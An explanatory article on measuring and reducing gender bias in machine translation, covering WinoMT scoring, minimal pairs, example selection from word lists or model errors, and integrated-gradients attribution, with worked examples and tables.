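# Reducing Bias in Language Models with Examples Chosen by Model Diagnostics

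## Gender errors in machine translation and how they are scored

Gender bias in machine translation is the tendency of a system to give people the wrong grammatical gender, or to favour one gender when the text doesn't specify it. It shows most clearly with occupations. In the English sentence "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery", neither "mechanic" nor "clerk" is marked for gender, but a Spanish translator must choose between "el mecánico" for a man and "la mecánica" for a woman. The feminine form fits here because the natural reading is that "she" is the mechanic, who won the money and bought a present with it. Translation systems often get such sentences wrong. One remedy is to show the system well-chosen translated examples, during training or in the prompt. A newer group of methods picks those examples using a diagnostic signal, which is a measurement of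 the model's own outputs, gradients or internal states. Whether the remedy is found to work depends on how one counts the errors.

A correct translation would be "La mecánica le dio un regalo al empleado porque ganó la lotería". Spanish usually drops the subject pronoun, so only the article and ending of "la mecánica" show that the mechanic is a woman. If a system writes "el mecánico", that information is lost. One gender error can also lead to another in the same sentence. In *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, Saunders and Byrne (2020) give an example in which their German system used the masculine form for a female developer. Because the system writes from left to right, it then also translated the unambiguous "she" as "er" (he).

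### Errors and defaults

A gender cue is a word, usually a pronoun, that settles the gender of the person an occupation names. In the mechanic sentence, the cue is "she". When a person's gender is settled by a cue, translating their occupation with the wrong gender is a mistranslation. Nothing in the sentence gives the clerk's gender, but the Spanish translator must still choose between the masculine "al empleado" and the feminine "a la empleada". Either is acceptable in a single sentence, so what matters is the pattern over thousands of sentences. A system has a masculine default if it translates nearly everyone as a man unless something overrides it.

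*ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) also uses "error" for a wrong gender despite a cue and "bias" for a lopsided choice without one. A linguist annotated Italian translations of sentences from TED talks, produced by two systems. TowerInstruct, a language model tuned for translation, translated a woman as a man 8 times and never did the reverse. When the English left a person's gender open, it chose the masculine in 215 of 250 cases. The older system mBART made 27 errors, 25 of which translated women as men, and in open cases it chose the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times. The linguist marked 909 mentions of people in the English originals as open and 650 as clearly male or female, so missing cues are common in such talks, although the standard test set concentrates on sentences that have a cue.

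It is less clear what a good default would be. Saunders and Byrne concede that a human translator, following the conventions of many languages, would probably also write a masculine form for "The doctor had been busy". In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) translated occupations out of Basque, which has no gendered pronouns, and compared the results with employment statistics for the Basque Country. One of their scores is 0 when a system produces feminine forms in the same proportion as women hold the job, and 1 when it produces twice that proportion. They found a systematic preference for masculine forms across the systems, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. But labour statistics are only one possible standard. A system that matched them would still use masculine forms for most mechanics, and someone who wants an even split or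 neutral wording would call that biased.

### How WinoMT works

Most of the scores in this field come from WinoMT, a test set that Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. It combines two older English collections, Winogender and WinoBias, written for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Winogender, from Rudinger and colleagues' *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), contains sentences that differ only in the gender of the pronoun. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) published WinoBias at the same time under the same main title.

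The mechanic sentence follows the first of the two WinoBias templates, in which one person does something involving another, followed by a conjunction, a pronoun and a circumstance. The reader can't tell from grammar alone who "she" is, and has to use knowledge about lotteries and presents. In the second template, where one person does something involving another "and then" does something for "her", the syntax is enough to identify the pronoun's referent. Zhao and colleagues labelled 40 occupations using US labour figures, in which women made up 4% of mechanics and 72% of clerks. A sentence with a female mechanic is therefore counter-stereotypical, and one with a male mechanic is stereotypical.

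WinoMT has 3,888 sentences. The pronoun refers to a man in 1,826 of them and to a woman in 1,822, and the other 240 use "they". *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) divides the same sentences into 1,584 stereotypical, 1,584 counter-stereotypical and 720 that are neither. The last group is the same size as Winogender's whole contribution, so comparisons between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences use only sentences from WinoBias.

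The test set contains no reference translations, so scoring uses three automatic steps instead. The system under test translates every sentence, an alignment program finds which Spanish words correspond to "the mechanic", and a morphological analyser identifies their gender. If it finds "la mecánica" where the pronoun was "she", the sentence counts as correct, regardless of how "the clerk" is translated.

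Stanovsky and colleagues checked this procedure against 9,600 human annotations and found 87% agreement on average, compared with 90% between the annotators themselves. Some of the remaining problems come from the languages. For example, French and Italian shorten the article to "l'" before a vowel in both genders, and some occupation words have only one form. When the analyser finds no gender, the sentence counts as an error. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, report that the analyser found no gender in 9% to 13% of Italian translations by three language models, which is enough to matter when two systems differ by a few points.

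### The measures and what they miss

Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the translated occupation matches the pronoun's gender. The other two original measures, ΔG and ΔS, are differences in score that should be near zero. ΔG is the score on sentences about men minus the score on sentences about women. ΔS is the score on stereotypical sentences minus the score on counter-stereotypical ones.

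The score behind ΔG is F1, which combines precision and recall. For masculine forms, precision is the share of the system's masculine translations that are right, and recall is the share of men who received a masculine translation. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Stanovsky and colleagues use F1 for ΔS too, but Saunders and Byrne describe ΔS as a difference in accuracy. ΔS figures from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable.

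A system that always writes masculine forms can get a perfect score on ΔS, the measure meant to catch stereotyping, even though it gets the gender of every woman wrong. On a test set of 500 sentences about men and 500 about women, each split equally between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical roles, its accuracy is 50%. Masculine recall is 1 and masculine precision is 0.5, so masculine F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Feminine F1 is 0 because the system never produces a feminine form, so ΔG is about 67 points. In the stereotypical half, the system gets the male mechanics right and the female clerks wrong. In the counter-stereotypical half, it gets the male clerks right and the female mechanics wrong. Accuracy is 50% in both halves, so ΔS is 0.

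Saunders and Byrne warned about this and reported the ratio of masculine to feminine outputs as a check. The 2019 tests by Stanovsky and colleagues include a similar case. The commercial system SYSTRAN, translating into Arabic, had an accuracy of 47.0%, a ΔG of 49.4 and a ΔS of 5.3. Microsoft's German system showed the opposite pattern, with 74.1% accuracy, a ΔG of 0.0 and a ΔS of 30.2. It was equally accurate for men and women overall, but much more accurate when they held jobs stereotypically associated with their gender.

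Even accuracy overrates a system that ignores the pronoun, because always guessing the same gender is right about half the time. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, proposed minimal pair accuracy to correct for this. They pair each sentence with a copy that differs only in the pronoun, such as "because she won the lottery" and "because he won the lottery". The pair counts only if the first translation has "la mecánica" and the second has "el mecánico". A system that always uses the masculine scores 0, and random guessing would score 25%, since both guesses must be right. The small English–Italian model OPUS-MT reached 42.6% accuracy on WinoMT but only 6.1% minimal pair accuracy, well below random guessing. This is expected of a system that tends to repeat the same form in both sentences, since doing so always fails the pair.

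All of these measures need a gender cue in the source sentence. For sentences without one, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues added a measure called prior bias, which is the split between masculine and feminine forms in a model's translations. They replaced the pronouns in WinoMT with "they" or "them" ("because they won the lottery"), adjusted the verbs, and counted the masculine and feminine forms, excluding translations in which the analyser detected no gender. They report the percentage of each form rather than a score, because neither form is right or wrong.

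Four imaginary systems on a balanced test set show how the measures divide the work:

| Behaviour of the system | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | Minimal pair accuracy | Masculine share without a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50% | 67 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Always the stereotype | 50% | 0 | 100 | 0% | about 50% |
| Random choice | 50% | 0 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| Follows every cue, otherwise masculine | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

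The bottom row matters most for judging remedies, because some current models are moving towards the pattern it describes. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026), by Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, reports that the translation model TowerPlus has a minimal pair accuracy of 87.0% into Spanish but also a 92.8% masculine prior. A method that teaches a model to follow "she" may therefore leave it translating "the clerk" as male just as often when nothing in the sentence indicates gender, and WinoMT accuracy alone would not reveal this.

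### Where examples can act

Examples can change a model's translations in two ways. One is by changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, which affects every sentence it translates afterwards. Fine-tuning does this by training a finished model a little further on an additional dataset, usually a small one. Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned on only 388 sentences, one masculine and one feminine for each of 194 occupations. Every sentence said that a member of some profession "finished his work" or "finished her work". For example, "The mechanic finished her work" would be paired with "La mecánica terminó su trabajo". A model trained on such narrow material can lose some of its general ability, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Counterfactual data augmentation, which adds gender-swapped copies of training sentences, also changes the parameters.

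Few-shot prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user places several solved examples, called demonstrations, before the sentence to translate, and the model imitates them. *A Tale of Pronouns* (Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2023) used four demonstrations with human translations. The method suits people who cannot modify the model because it requires no retraining. However, it makes each request longer, its effect lasts only for that request, and it needs a model that can learn from examples in its input, which a conventional translation system generally cannot do.

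Either route may damage the rest of the translation, so researchers also report a general quality score. BLEU counts how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, and it hardly reflects gender errors. If the correct Spanish sentence above is the reference and a translation differs only in having "El mecánico" instead of "La mecánica", ten of the twelve words still match, as do nine of the eleven two-word sequences, eight of the ten three-word sequences and seven of the nine four-word sequences. BLEU takes the geometric mean of those four shares, which is about 81 out of 100, ignoring punctuation. Any other two wrong words at the start of the sentence would lower the score by the same amount.

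Instead of counting matches, COMET uses a trained model to estimate how human judges would rate the translation, usually from the source, the translation and a reference. It can recognise a valid paraphrase that BLEU would penalise. But it still measures overall quality, so one wrong gender ending may not change the score much. Since WinoMT has no references, papers compute BLEU on other texts, such as news or parliamentary debates, and a single table may therefore combine a bias score from one kind of sentence with a quality score from another. *MT-GenEval*, by Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, avoids this by providing references in both genders for its sentences. Researchers can then subtract the BLEU score for the feminine versions from the score for the masculine ones to see whether a system translates the feminine versions worse.

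### What template sentences and two genders leave out

WinoMT sentences are artificial. Each has one pronoun and at most two people it could refer to, and Stanovsky and colleagues expected that developers could easily overfit a model to the set. In some sentences, the pronoun could plausibly refer to either person. For example, perhaps the clerk won the lottery and the mechanic brought a present to congratulate her, in which case "el mecánico" is not an error. Such cases should be a minority, since people agreed on the referent roughly 95% of the time in the two source collections. Still, Murillo and colleagues had to correct grammatical errors, logical failures and unnatural phrasing when they adapted the set to Basque.

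The templates are also deliberately hard, so a WinoMT error rate doesn't estimate how often a system misgenders people in daily use. Zhao and colleagues saw this with a neural coreference system trained with placeholders instead of names. It had a gap of more than 21 points between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences on the harder WinoBias template, but its score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9 when they swapped the genders in ordinary text. With enough other clues in the text, the stereotype had little effect. Currey and colleagues built their test from Wikipedia sentences for this reason, and there too a pair counts only if the system gets both the original and its gender-swapped version right.

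The labour statistics, the morphological analysers and the grammar of the target languages are also restricted to two genders. According to Saunders and Byrne, those languages lack widely accepted non-binary forms. Attanasio and colleagues treat the 240 "they" sentences in WinoMT as calling for a gender-neutral translation, while the prior bias measure uses "they" to stand for no gender information. When Attanasio and colleagues translated the 240 sentences into Spanish with Flan-T5, they could match the occupation to a known form in 173 cases. The official WinoMT analysis labelled 54% of these masculine and 9% feminine, and could not identify the rest.

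## Which examples count as counter-stereotypical: word lists and the model's own errors

Counter-stereotypical examples can be identified from a word list or from the model's own translations. With a list, an example qualifies if labour statistics or human annotators link the occupation to another gender. With the model's translations, an example qualifies if the model gets it wrong or translates it without using the gender cue. A list is the same for every system, whereas failures differ between models and even between target languages. If a model keeps translating female mechanics as men, both methods would usually select a female mechanic, but they often produce different results for nurses.

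### What goes into a list

WinoMT uses a list by Zhao and colleagues, based on US figures for 2017, that labels each occupation by the gender of the majority of its workers. Salespeople (48% women) therefore count as a male occupation and editors (52% women) as a female one. This makes a male editor just as counter-stereotypical as a male secretary, although 95% of secretaries were women.

The job titles also match the government's categories only loosely. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) uses only 32 of the 40 occupations because the other eight, including "manager", "teacher" and "clerk", were too ambiguous. An "attendant", for example, could work on a plane or in a car park. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) keeps all 40 but uses a handmade mapping, in which "laborer" covers everyone whose job requires significant manual labour.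 The list's age is a smaller problem, at least for some jobs. Women made up 89% of housekeepers in the original list and 87.7% in the 2024 figures that Manna and colleagues cite.

Human ratings give a somewhat different list from labour statistics. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compares labour statistics for 106 occupations with ratings from an earlier study, in which people judged how male or female each job seemed. The median occupation was 47.3% male in the statistics and 56.5% male in the ratings. Ten language models then each wrote 75 story openings about a person in each job. For all ten models, the ranking of jobs in the stories from most male to most female was closer to the human ratings than to the labour statistics. Ratings may therefore be better for predicting which jobs a model treats as more male than others.

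However, neither list would have predicted the models' overall preference for female characters. Women were the main characters in at least 80% of the stories for 35 occupations, while men reached that share for only 5. The models even tended to make lawyers women, although a female lawyer is counter-stereotypical on Zhao and colleagues' list. Translation models, by contrast, usually favour masculine forms. A default measured in one task may not hold in another, so a diagnostic signal for translation should come from translations.

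### Balanced sentences from Wikipedia

A list can also be used to collect real sentences, as well as to label template sentences. *OCCGEN* (Costa-jussà, Basta and colleagues, 2022) describes a toolkit that extracts real translated sentences, balanced by gender within each occupation. It starts from Wikidata, which records people's occupations and gender and links to their Wikipedia biographies. The user chooses the languages, and the toolkit downloads the biographies of people who have a biography in every chosen language. It then splits the biographies into sentences and looks for those about the same person that are translations of each other.

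For this search, an encoder turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together whatever their language. The toolkit scores a candidate pair x and y by

margin(x, y) = cos(x, y) / [Σ cos(x, z)/2k + Σ cos(y, z)/2k].

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The first sum runs over the k sentences in the other language nearest to x, and the second does the same for y. A score well above 1 means x and y resemble each other much more than they resemble their other near neighbours. The toolkit keeps pairs above a chosen threshold.

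The toolkit's last step is to balance the genders within each occupation. If an occupation has four women with five sentences between them and seven men with ten sentences, the toolkit keeps at most four people and five sentences of each gender, preferring the better-aligned sentences. It drops any occupation with only one gender.

For English, Spanish, Russian and Arabic together, Costa-jussà and colleagues started with 15,421 people in 644 occupations and ended with 524 sentences about 286 people in 59 occupations. Much of the loss came from finding sentences that matched across all four languages, and much came from balancing the numbers of men and women, since Wikipedia had about three times as many men. A second set, for English and Swahili, has 730 sentences covering 38 occupations.

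Both are test sets that people corrected after automatic extraction. Costa-jussà and colleagues also released training data for English with Arabic, Spanish and Russian, but left it unbalanced to keep as much data as possible. They propose balancing it later and fine-tuning on it, but did not test whether that reduces bias.

OccGen includes equal numbers of both genders, so it doesn't require a rule for which gender is stereotypical for an editor. That avoids the bare-majority problem, but it also means that every occupation gets the same treatment whether or not a model has trouble with it. Balance also doesn't guarantee that each sentence has a usable gender cue. The only hint of gender in one sentence, "Sopita Tanasan is a Thai weightlifter", is the name, and a system translated it into Spanish with the masculine "levantador". Training on a corrected translation might teach a model something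 about Thai names or about weightlifters, but not to follow the word "she".

### The nurse test

Women made up 90% of nurses on Zhao and colleagues' list, so someone choosing counter-stereotypical examples by the list would show the model male nurses. Accuracy scores for four groups of WinoMT sentences show that whether this makes sense depends on the model. Attanasio and colleagues tested mT0 and Flan-T5, two openly available models trained to follow instructions. The Italian scores for mBART come from Manna and colleagues. Their March 2026 study provides the Italian scores for Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, and TowerInstruct, a version of Llama 2 trained further for translation.

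| Model and target language | Women in male-dominated jobs | Men in female-dominated jobs | Women in female-dominated jobs | Men in male-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0, Spanish | 11.5% | 86.0% | 36.6% | 94.3% |
| mT0, German | 21.7% | 86.2% | 38.9% | 91.9% |
| Flan-T5, Spanish | 39.5% | 80.0% | 76.4% | 95.0% |
| Flan-T5, German | 68.1% | 77.1% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| mBART, Italian | 35.9% | 71.9% | 61.0% | 92.2% |
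| Llama 2, Italian | 9.9% | 70.2% | 39.5% | 90.2% |
| TowerInstruct, Italian | 40.9% | 58.4% | 65.4% | 86.5% |

For mT0 in Spanish, the list is a poor guide to the model's errors. Half of the examples it labels counter-stereotypical are men in female-dominated jobs, where the model is already right 86.0% of the time. The list leaves out women in the same jobs, where the model is right only 36.6% of the time. If the four groups are equally large, as they nearly are in the test set, women in female-dominated jobs account for 37% of the model's errors and men in those jobs for 8%. The model defaults to the masculine, which causes errors for female nurses as well as female mechanics.

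In Spanish, by contrast, Flan-T5 does about equally well with men and women in female-dominated jobs (80.0% and 76.4%) and does poorly mainly with women in male-dominated ones (39.5%). Half of the examples chosen from a word list would therefore address this weakness. In German, however, the model does slightly better with women in male-dominated jobs than with women in female-dominated jobs, so the stereotype label hardly helps to find the women it misgenders.

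The list is partly right, because women in male-dominated jobs are the group with the lowest accuracy in all the other rows. Someone who could not test the model would do reasonably well to pick examples of female mechanics and developers and leave out male nurses.

These are averages over 20 occupations per group, and the men in female-dominated jobs include accountants and editors as well as nurses. Sentences about male nurses can still be difficult to translate. Given "they" instead of a gendered pronoun, Flan-T5 used only feminine forms for nurses and receptionists, and it wrote "La enfermera" for the nurse even in "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because he was caring". Choosing examples by the model's errors would catch this sentence, because that method works sentence by sentence and needs no assumption about the group.

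### Why an error is not always a good example

Some errors are not useful as examples. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that Spanish "sastre" (tailor) and French "soldat" (soldier) have no feminine inflection, and that Hebrew spells the male and female "baker" identically without vowel marks. Selecting every failure would include these cases, along with sentences in which the automatic analyser failed to recognise a correct form, so someone has to check the examples before using them.

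Other errors occur when a model can produce the right word but fails to connect it to the pronoun. Google Translate rendered a female baker in Spanish as "el panadero", then wrote "la panadera bonita" when Stanovsky and colleagues changed "the baker" to "the pretty baker". Adding "pretty" for women and "handsome" for men throughout WinoMT raised Google Translate's Spanish accuracy from 53.1% to 63.5%, so the system could evidently produce many of the forms it had failed to use. A good example might plausibly fix this kind of failure, since the model has to learn only when to use the form.

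A correct translation can hide the same weakness. When mT0 writes "el mecánico" for a male mechanic, it may be following "he" or writing what it would have written anyway, and its 11.5% accuracy for women in such jobs suggests the latter. A diagnostic that tests whether the model uses the pronoun would select this sentence, but one that looks only at errors would not. On its own, the sentence would probably teach very little to a model that defaults to the masculine, but pairing it with an otherwise identical sentence about a woman helps to show that the pronoun determines the form.

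### How newer translation models fail

Further training changes which examples a model needs. In March 2026, Manna and colleagues found that TowerInstruct got the gender right for 52.0% of women across WinoMT when translating into Italian, compared with 23.3% for Llama 2. Accuracy for men was lower in TowerInstruct, at 72.9% compared with 80.8%. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, since the share of translations with no detectable gender rose from 9.4% to 12.8%, but that rise is too small to explain the whole drop. The gain for women seems to come from instruction tuning on translation-related tasks, because TowerBase, an intermediate version further trained only on multilingual text, scored 22.6% for women.

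Llama 2 does much better with men in female-dominated jobs than with women in them, while TowerInstruct does somewhat worse with the men (58.4% against 65.4%). Examples of male nurses are therefore worth showing to TowerInstruct but not to Llama 2.

Minimal pair accuracy shows a similar shift. In a later study by Manna and colleagues of translation models in four languages, the best model, TowerPlus, scored 64.3% in Italian, 70.5% in French, 79.9% in German and 87.0% in Spanish. Gemma 2, the general-purpose model it was built from, scored between 10.2% and 23.9%. Of the Italian pairs that TowerPlus got right, 56% involved male-dominated jobs. Since each type of job makes up about half of the pairs, this works out to roughly 72% correct for male-dominated jobs and 57% for female-dominated ones. Llama 2 had the opposite imbalance, with about 6% correct for male-dominated jobs and 19% for female-dominated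 ones. In the March study, it never produced "la meccanica", the Italian for a female mechanic.

When the source gave no cue, TowerPlus still chose masculine forms in 89.1% to 92.8% of cases, and in every language it did so more often than Gemma 2. GemmaX2, another translation model built on Gemma 2, chose them less often than Gemma 2, in 69.1% to 78.1% of cases, although its minimal pair accuracy was lower than that of TowerPlus. Choosing examples by gender errors can improve only how well a model follows the cue, because a sentence without a cue has no wrong gender. To find examples that address the model's default gender, one would have to measure how strongly it favors one gender for each occupation.

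The models in this comparison have 7 or 9 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems. Those systems can still make gender errors. On July 26, 2026, ChatGPT used the feminine "la governante" for a male housekeeper when translating into Italian, as it had in Manna and colleagues' example from March 2025. The masculine "il governante" usually means a ruler, so the error may partly reflect a gap in Italian vocabulary, and the housekeeper may be a poor example for teaching gender.

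### Five kinds of diagnostic signal

Researchers can look for a model's weak points in several places, depending mainly on how much of the model they can access.

| Diagnostic signal | What it reads | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output errors | Whether the translated gender matches the cue | Translations only |
| Change under a gender swap | Whether the form changes when "he" becomes "she" | Translations only, two per example |
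| Input attribution | How much the pronoun contributed to the translated occupation | Usually the model's weights |
| Internal features | Activity in particular parts of the model | The model's internal states |
| Influence of training data | Which training examples pushed the model towards an output | The weights and the training data |

Output errors are the easiest signal to collect. Stanovsky and colleagues scored four commercial translation systems using only their public interfaces. But finding errors requires sentences for which the right gender is known, and it misses the male mechanic whom the model gets right only because it defaults to male. Swapping the pronoun's gender and translating again can reveal this default, but the test requires knowing whom the pronoun refers to. If it refers to the mechanic, the clerk's gender should stay the same.

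Attribution gives each input word a score for its contribution to an output word, so a low score for the pronoun can flag a sentence even if nobody has marked the correct gender. Attanasio and colleagues used a method that needs the model's weights, so they left GPT-3.5 out of this part of their work. The method is also slow, since computing the scores took 117 of the 184 hours of processing in their experiments, compared with 53 for translation. They first had to find the occupation in each translation, which succeeded for 70% of mT0's Spanish output but only 39% of Flan-T5's German output.

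Other signals come from the model's internal features. Manna and colleagues measured attention heads, small components that help determine how much the model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next one. They looked for heads that gave the pronoun a high weight when the model was writing the occupation. A high weight doesn't prove that the model uses the information, so they also switched those heads off and checked whether the gender changed. This test requires being able to alter the model while it runs. They used the heads to explain the model's behaviour, not to choose examples, but a sentence in which such heads give "she" little weight would be a natural candidate example.

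Influence functions estimate which training examples caused a model's behavior, while the other signals mostly identify sentences the model handles badly. Influence functions can therefore help developers choose which examples to remove or reweight, as well as which to add. They are also the most demanding to use because they require the training data, which developers often don't release even when they release the model's weights.

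## What an attribution score shows about a model's use of the pronoun

Attanasio and colleagues use attribution scores to choose demonstrations. They look for sentences in which the pronoun contributed little to the translated occupation, translate some of them correctly by hand, and place these in the prompt. The argument for doing this has three premises:

1. Models misgender people because they overlook the gender cue.
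2. A low attribution score for the pronoun shows that the model overlooked it.
3. A corrected example of an overlooked pronoun teaches the model more than a random example does.

Flan-T5's accuracy rose with demonstrations chosen this way, but demonstrations can help for reasons unrelated to why someone chose them. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether models overlook the pronoun and whether a low attribution score indicates that they do.

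### Overlooking the pronoun or overruling it

Minimal pairs give the clearest evidence that pronouns often don't affect the translation. In a 2025 study, Manna and colleagues found that NLLB-200, a model that translates between 200 languages, got both sentences right in only 30.2% of Italian pairs, and mBART did so in 38.5%. Yet both models gave the right gender in more than half of the individual sentences.

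However, a failed pair doesn't prove that the model ignored the pronoun. "She" may make the feminine form more likely, but the model may still write "el mecánico" because its masculine default is stronger. A score that measures the pronoun's influence inside the model therefore need not be low when a pair fails.

There is some evidence that a model can register the pronoun without acting on it. In March 2026, Manna and colleagues compared Llama 2 with TowerBase and TowerInstruct, two translation models built from it. They measured how much weight the attention heads gave to "she" while the model was writing the Italian word for her occupation. In one prominent head, the weight rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. In another, it rose from 0.12 in Llama 2 to 0.16 in both translation models. These heads gave "she" a weight of at most 0.04 when the model was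 writing the other person's occupation, so they seem to connect the pronoun with the right person.

Minimal pair accuracy was 13.1% for Llama 2, 12.3% for TowerBase and 36.7% for TowerInstruct. TowerBase thus gave "she" more weight than Llama 2 did without translating more pairs correctly. Manna and colleagues measured the weights only on pairs that each model got right, so the weights don't show what happens inside a model when it fails. Even so, the results make it risky to assume that a model misgenders women only when it fails to register the pronoun.

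### How integrated gradients works

Attanasio and colleagues compute their scores with integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017. A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so one can compute a gradient for every number in the list. The gradient at the actual input can be misleading, though, because it describes only small changes around that point. Integrated gradients therefore averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, which is an uninformative input such as all zeros, to the actual input:

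IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, and F is the model's score for the output word. The index i picks out one number in the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

In an imaginary model, each word is a single number. The pronoun p is 2 for "he" and −2 for "she", and the occupation o is 1 for "mechanic". The score for the Spanish word "mecánico" is F = po + 3o, and the model writes it whenever the score is positive. The baseline sets both p and o to 0.

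With "he", the score is 2 + 3 = 5. The gradient for the pronoun equals o, which grows from 0 to 1 along the path and averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by p gives "he" an attribution of 1. The gradient for the occupation is p + 3, which grows from 3 to 5 and averages 4, so "mechanic" gets an attribution of 4. The two attributions add up to 5, the amount the score rose from the baseline, as they always do with integrated gradients. Using only the gradients at the actual input would have given 2 and 5, which add up to 7.

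With "she", the score is −2 + 3 = 1, so the model still writes "mecánico" and misgenders the mechanic. The attributions are now −1 for "she" and 2 for "mechanic". The minus sign shows that "she" counted against the masculine form, but the occupation outweighed it.

A computer usually cannot calculate the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient at a limited number of points. Attanasio and colleagues used 16 steps. In the imaginary model, 16 evenly spaced points would give "he" an attribution between 0.94 and 1.06 instead of 1, depending on where the points lie. Gradients in a large language model can change much less smoothly, so the error may be greater. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in the score is one way to check for this error.

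### From many attributions to one score

Real embeddings contain many numbers, and models often split a word into several pieces, called sub-words. Each pair of an English word and a Spanish word therefore comes with a whole table of attributions. Attanasio and colleagues reduce it to one number in two steps:

- For each dimension of the embedding, they keep the value furthest from zero among the sub-words, including its sign. From 0.01, −0.3 and 0.1, they would keep −0.3.
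- They then take the Euclidean norm across the dimensions, which means squaring the values, adding them up and taking the square root.

The pronoun-to-occupation score is the attribution score between an English pronoun and the Spanish or German word for the occupation it refers to.

The norm discards the signs of the attributions. With two dimensions, attributions of 0.3 and −0.4 give a score of 0.5, and so do −0.3 and 0.4. In the imaginary model, "he" and "she" would both score 1, although "he" supported "mecánico" and "she" opposed it. The score thus measures how strongly the pronoun influenced the model's choice of word, but not whether it supported or opposed that choice. The score can even be high when the pronoun had no net effect, since attributions of 0.4 and −0.4 cancel out but have a norm of 0.57.

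The score may also miss the pronoun's influence because Attanasio and colleagues measured it at the noun. A Spanish translator writes "la" before "mecánica", so the article already settles the gender. In November 2026, Manna and colleagues reported that the article and the noun had the same gender in 97.4% to 100% of the cases they could compare, across three translation models and three languages. If Flan-T5 used "she" to choose "la", and then used "la" to choose "mecánica", the pronoun could get a low score at the noun even though the model had used it.

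They also had to find the noun, because WinoMT records the pronoun's position but not the translated occupation's. They searched the translations for one masculine and one feminine form of each occupation. This located the occupation in 64% of Flan-T5's Spanish translations, but in only 39% of its German ones and 49% of mT0's. Many failures were harmless. For example, their Spanish list contained "maestra" for "teacher" but not "profesora". In German, Flan-T5 often used synonyms, left the English word untranslated or chose a wrong word.

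The scores therefore describe only sentences in which the model used the expected word. The accuracy figures published beside them seem to cover more sentences. For stereotypical sentences, each percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 792, the total number of such sentences for each gender. A group's score and its accuracy are thus only loosely comparable, especially in German.

### Scores for men and women

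These are the average pronoun-to-occupation scores for each group:

| Model and target language | Women in male-dominated jobs | Men in female-dominated jobs | Women in female-dominated jobs | Men in male-dominated jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, Spanish | 0.174 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.162 |
| Flan-T5, German | 0.254 | 0.221 | 0.266 | 0.149 |
| mT0, Spanish | 0.201 | 0.177 | 0.203 | 0.189 |
| mT0, German | 0.199 | 0.210 | 0.244 | 0.165 |

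Both models translate sentences about men in male-dominated jobs most accurately, yet these sentences have the lowest attribution scores in German and scores below or close to the average in Spanish. A low score therefore doesn't imply an error. It may mean that the model overlooked "he" and used the masculine form by default, which is correct for a male mechanic.

A high score does not guarantee a correct translation either. Women in female-dominated jobs have the highest score in three of the four rows, but mT0 gets the gender right for fewer than 40% of them in either language. For mT0 in Spanish, women in male-dominated jobs have a higher average score than either group of men, although the model misgenders nearly nine in ten of these women. By this measure, the pronoun "she" seems to have had plenty of influence on mT0's translations, but it usually did not determine the gender.

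Attanasio and colleagues point out that the score is higher for women than for men in six of the eight comparisons within a type of job. They also report higher scores for counter-stereotypical sentences in three of the four combinations of model and language, but this second pattern is weak. Averaging the two groups on each side gives a clear difference only for Flan-T5's German translations, 0.238 against 0.208. The other three differences are smaller than 0.01.

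The scores can't be read as each word's share of the influence on a translation. Attanasio and colleagues also measured how much the English occupation contributed to its own translation, and the pronoun has a higher average score than the occupation in 13 of the 16 groups. One would expect the opposite, since "mechanic" should matter far more than "she" for the choice of "mecánica" out of all the words in Spanish. The first word of the sentence, "The", which they included as a control, scores higher than the pronoun in 9 of the 16 groups. It isn't a perfect control, because in some sentences it belongs to the occupation in question, but it carries no information about anyone's gender. At best, one can compare the pronoun's score in one sentence with its score in another.

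### A contradiction about misgendered women

The most direct evidence for using low scores is a comparison between correct and wrong translations. Attanasio and colleagues averaged the pronoun's score over each kind and calculated the relative difference, combining both models and both languages:

| Group | Relative difference in the pronoun's score |
|---|---|
| Women in male-dominated jobs | −14.23% |
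| Men in female-dominated jobs | +5.03% |
| Women in female-dominated jobs | −13.80% |
| Men in male-dominated jobs | −2.58% |

"Reducing Bias in Language Models with Examples Chosen by Model Diagnostics" interprets the two large negative numbers as meaning that the pronoun counted about 14% less when the models mistranslated women, and concludes from this that models overlook the pronoun when they misgender people. But this interpretation contradicts the caption of the paper's table, which defines a positive number as a higher score in correct translations. By that definition, −14% means that the pronoun counted less when the models translated women correctly and more when they got them wrong.

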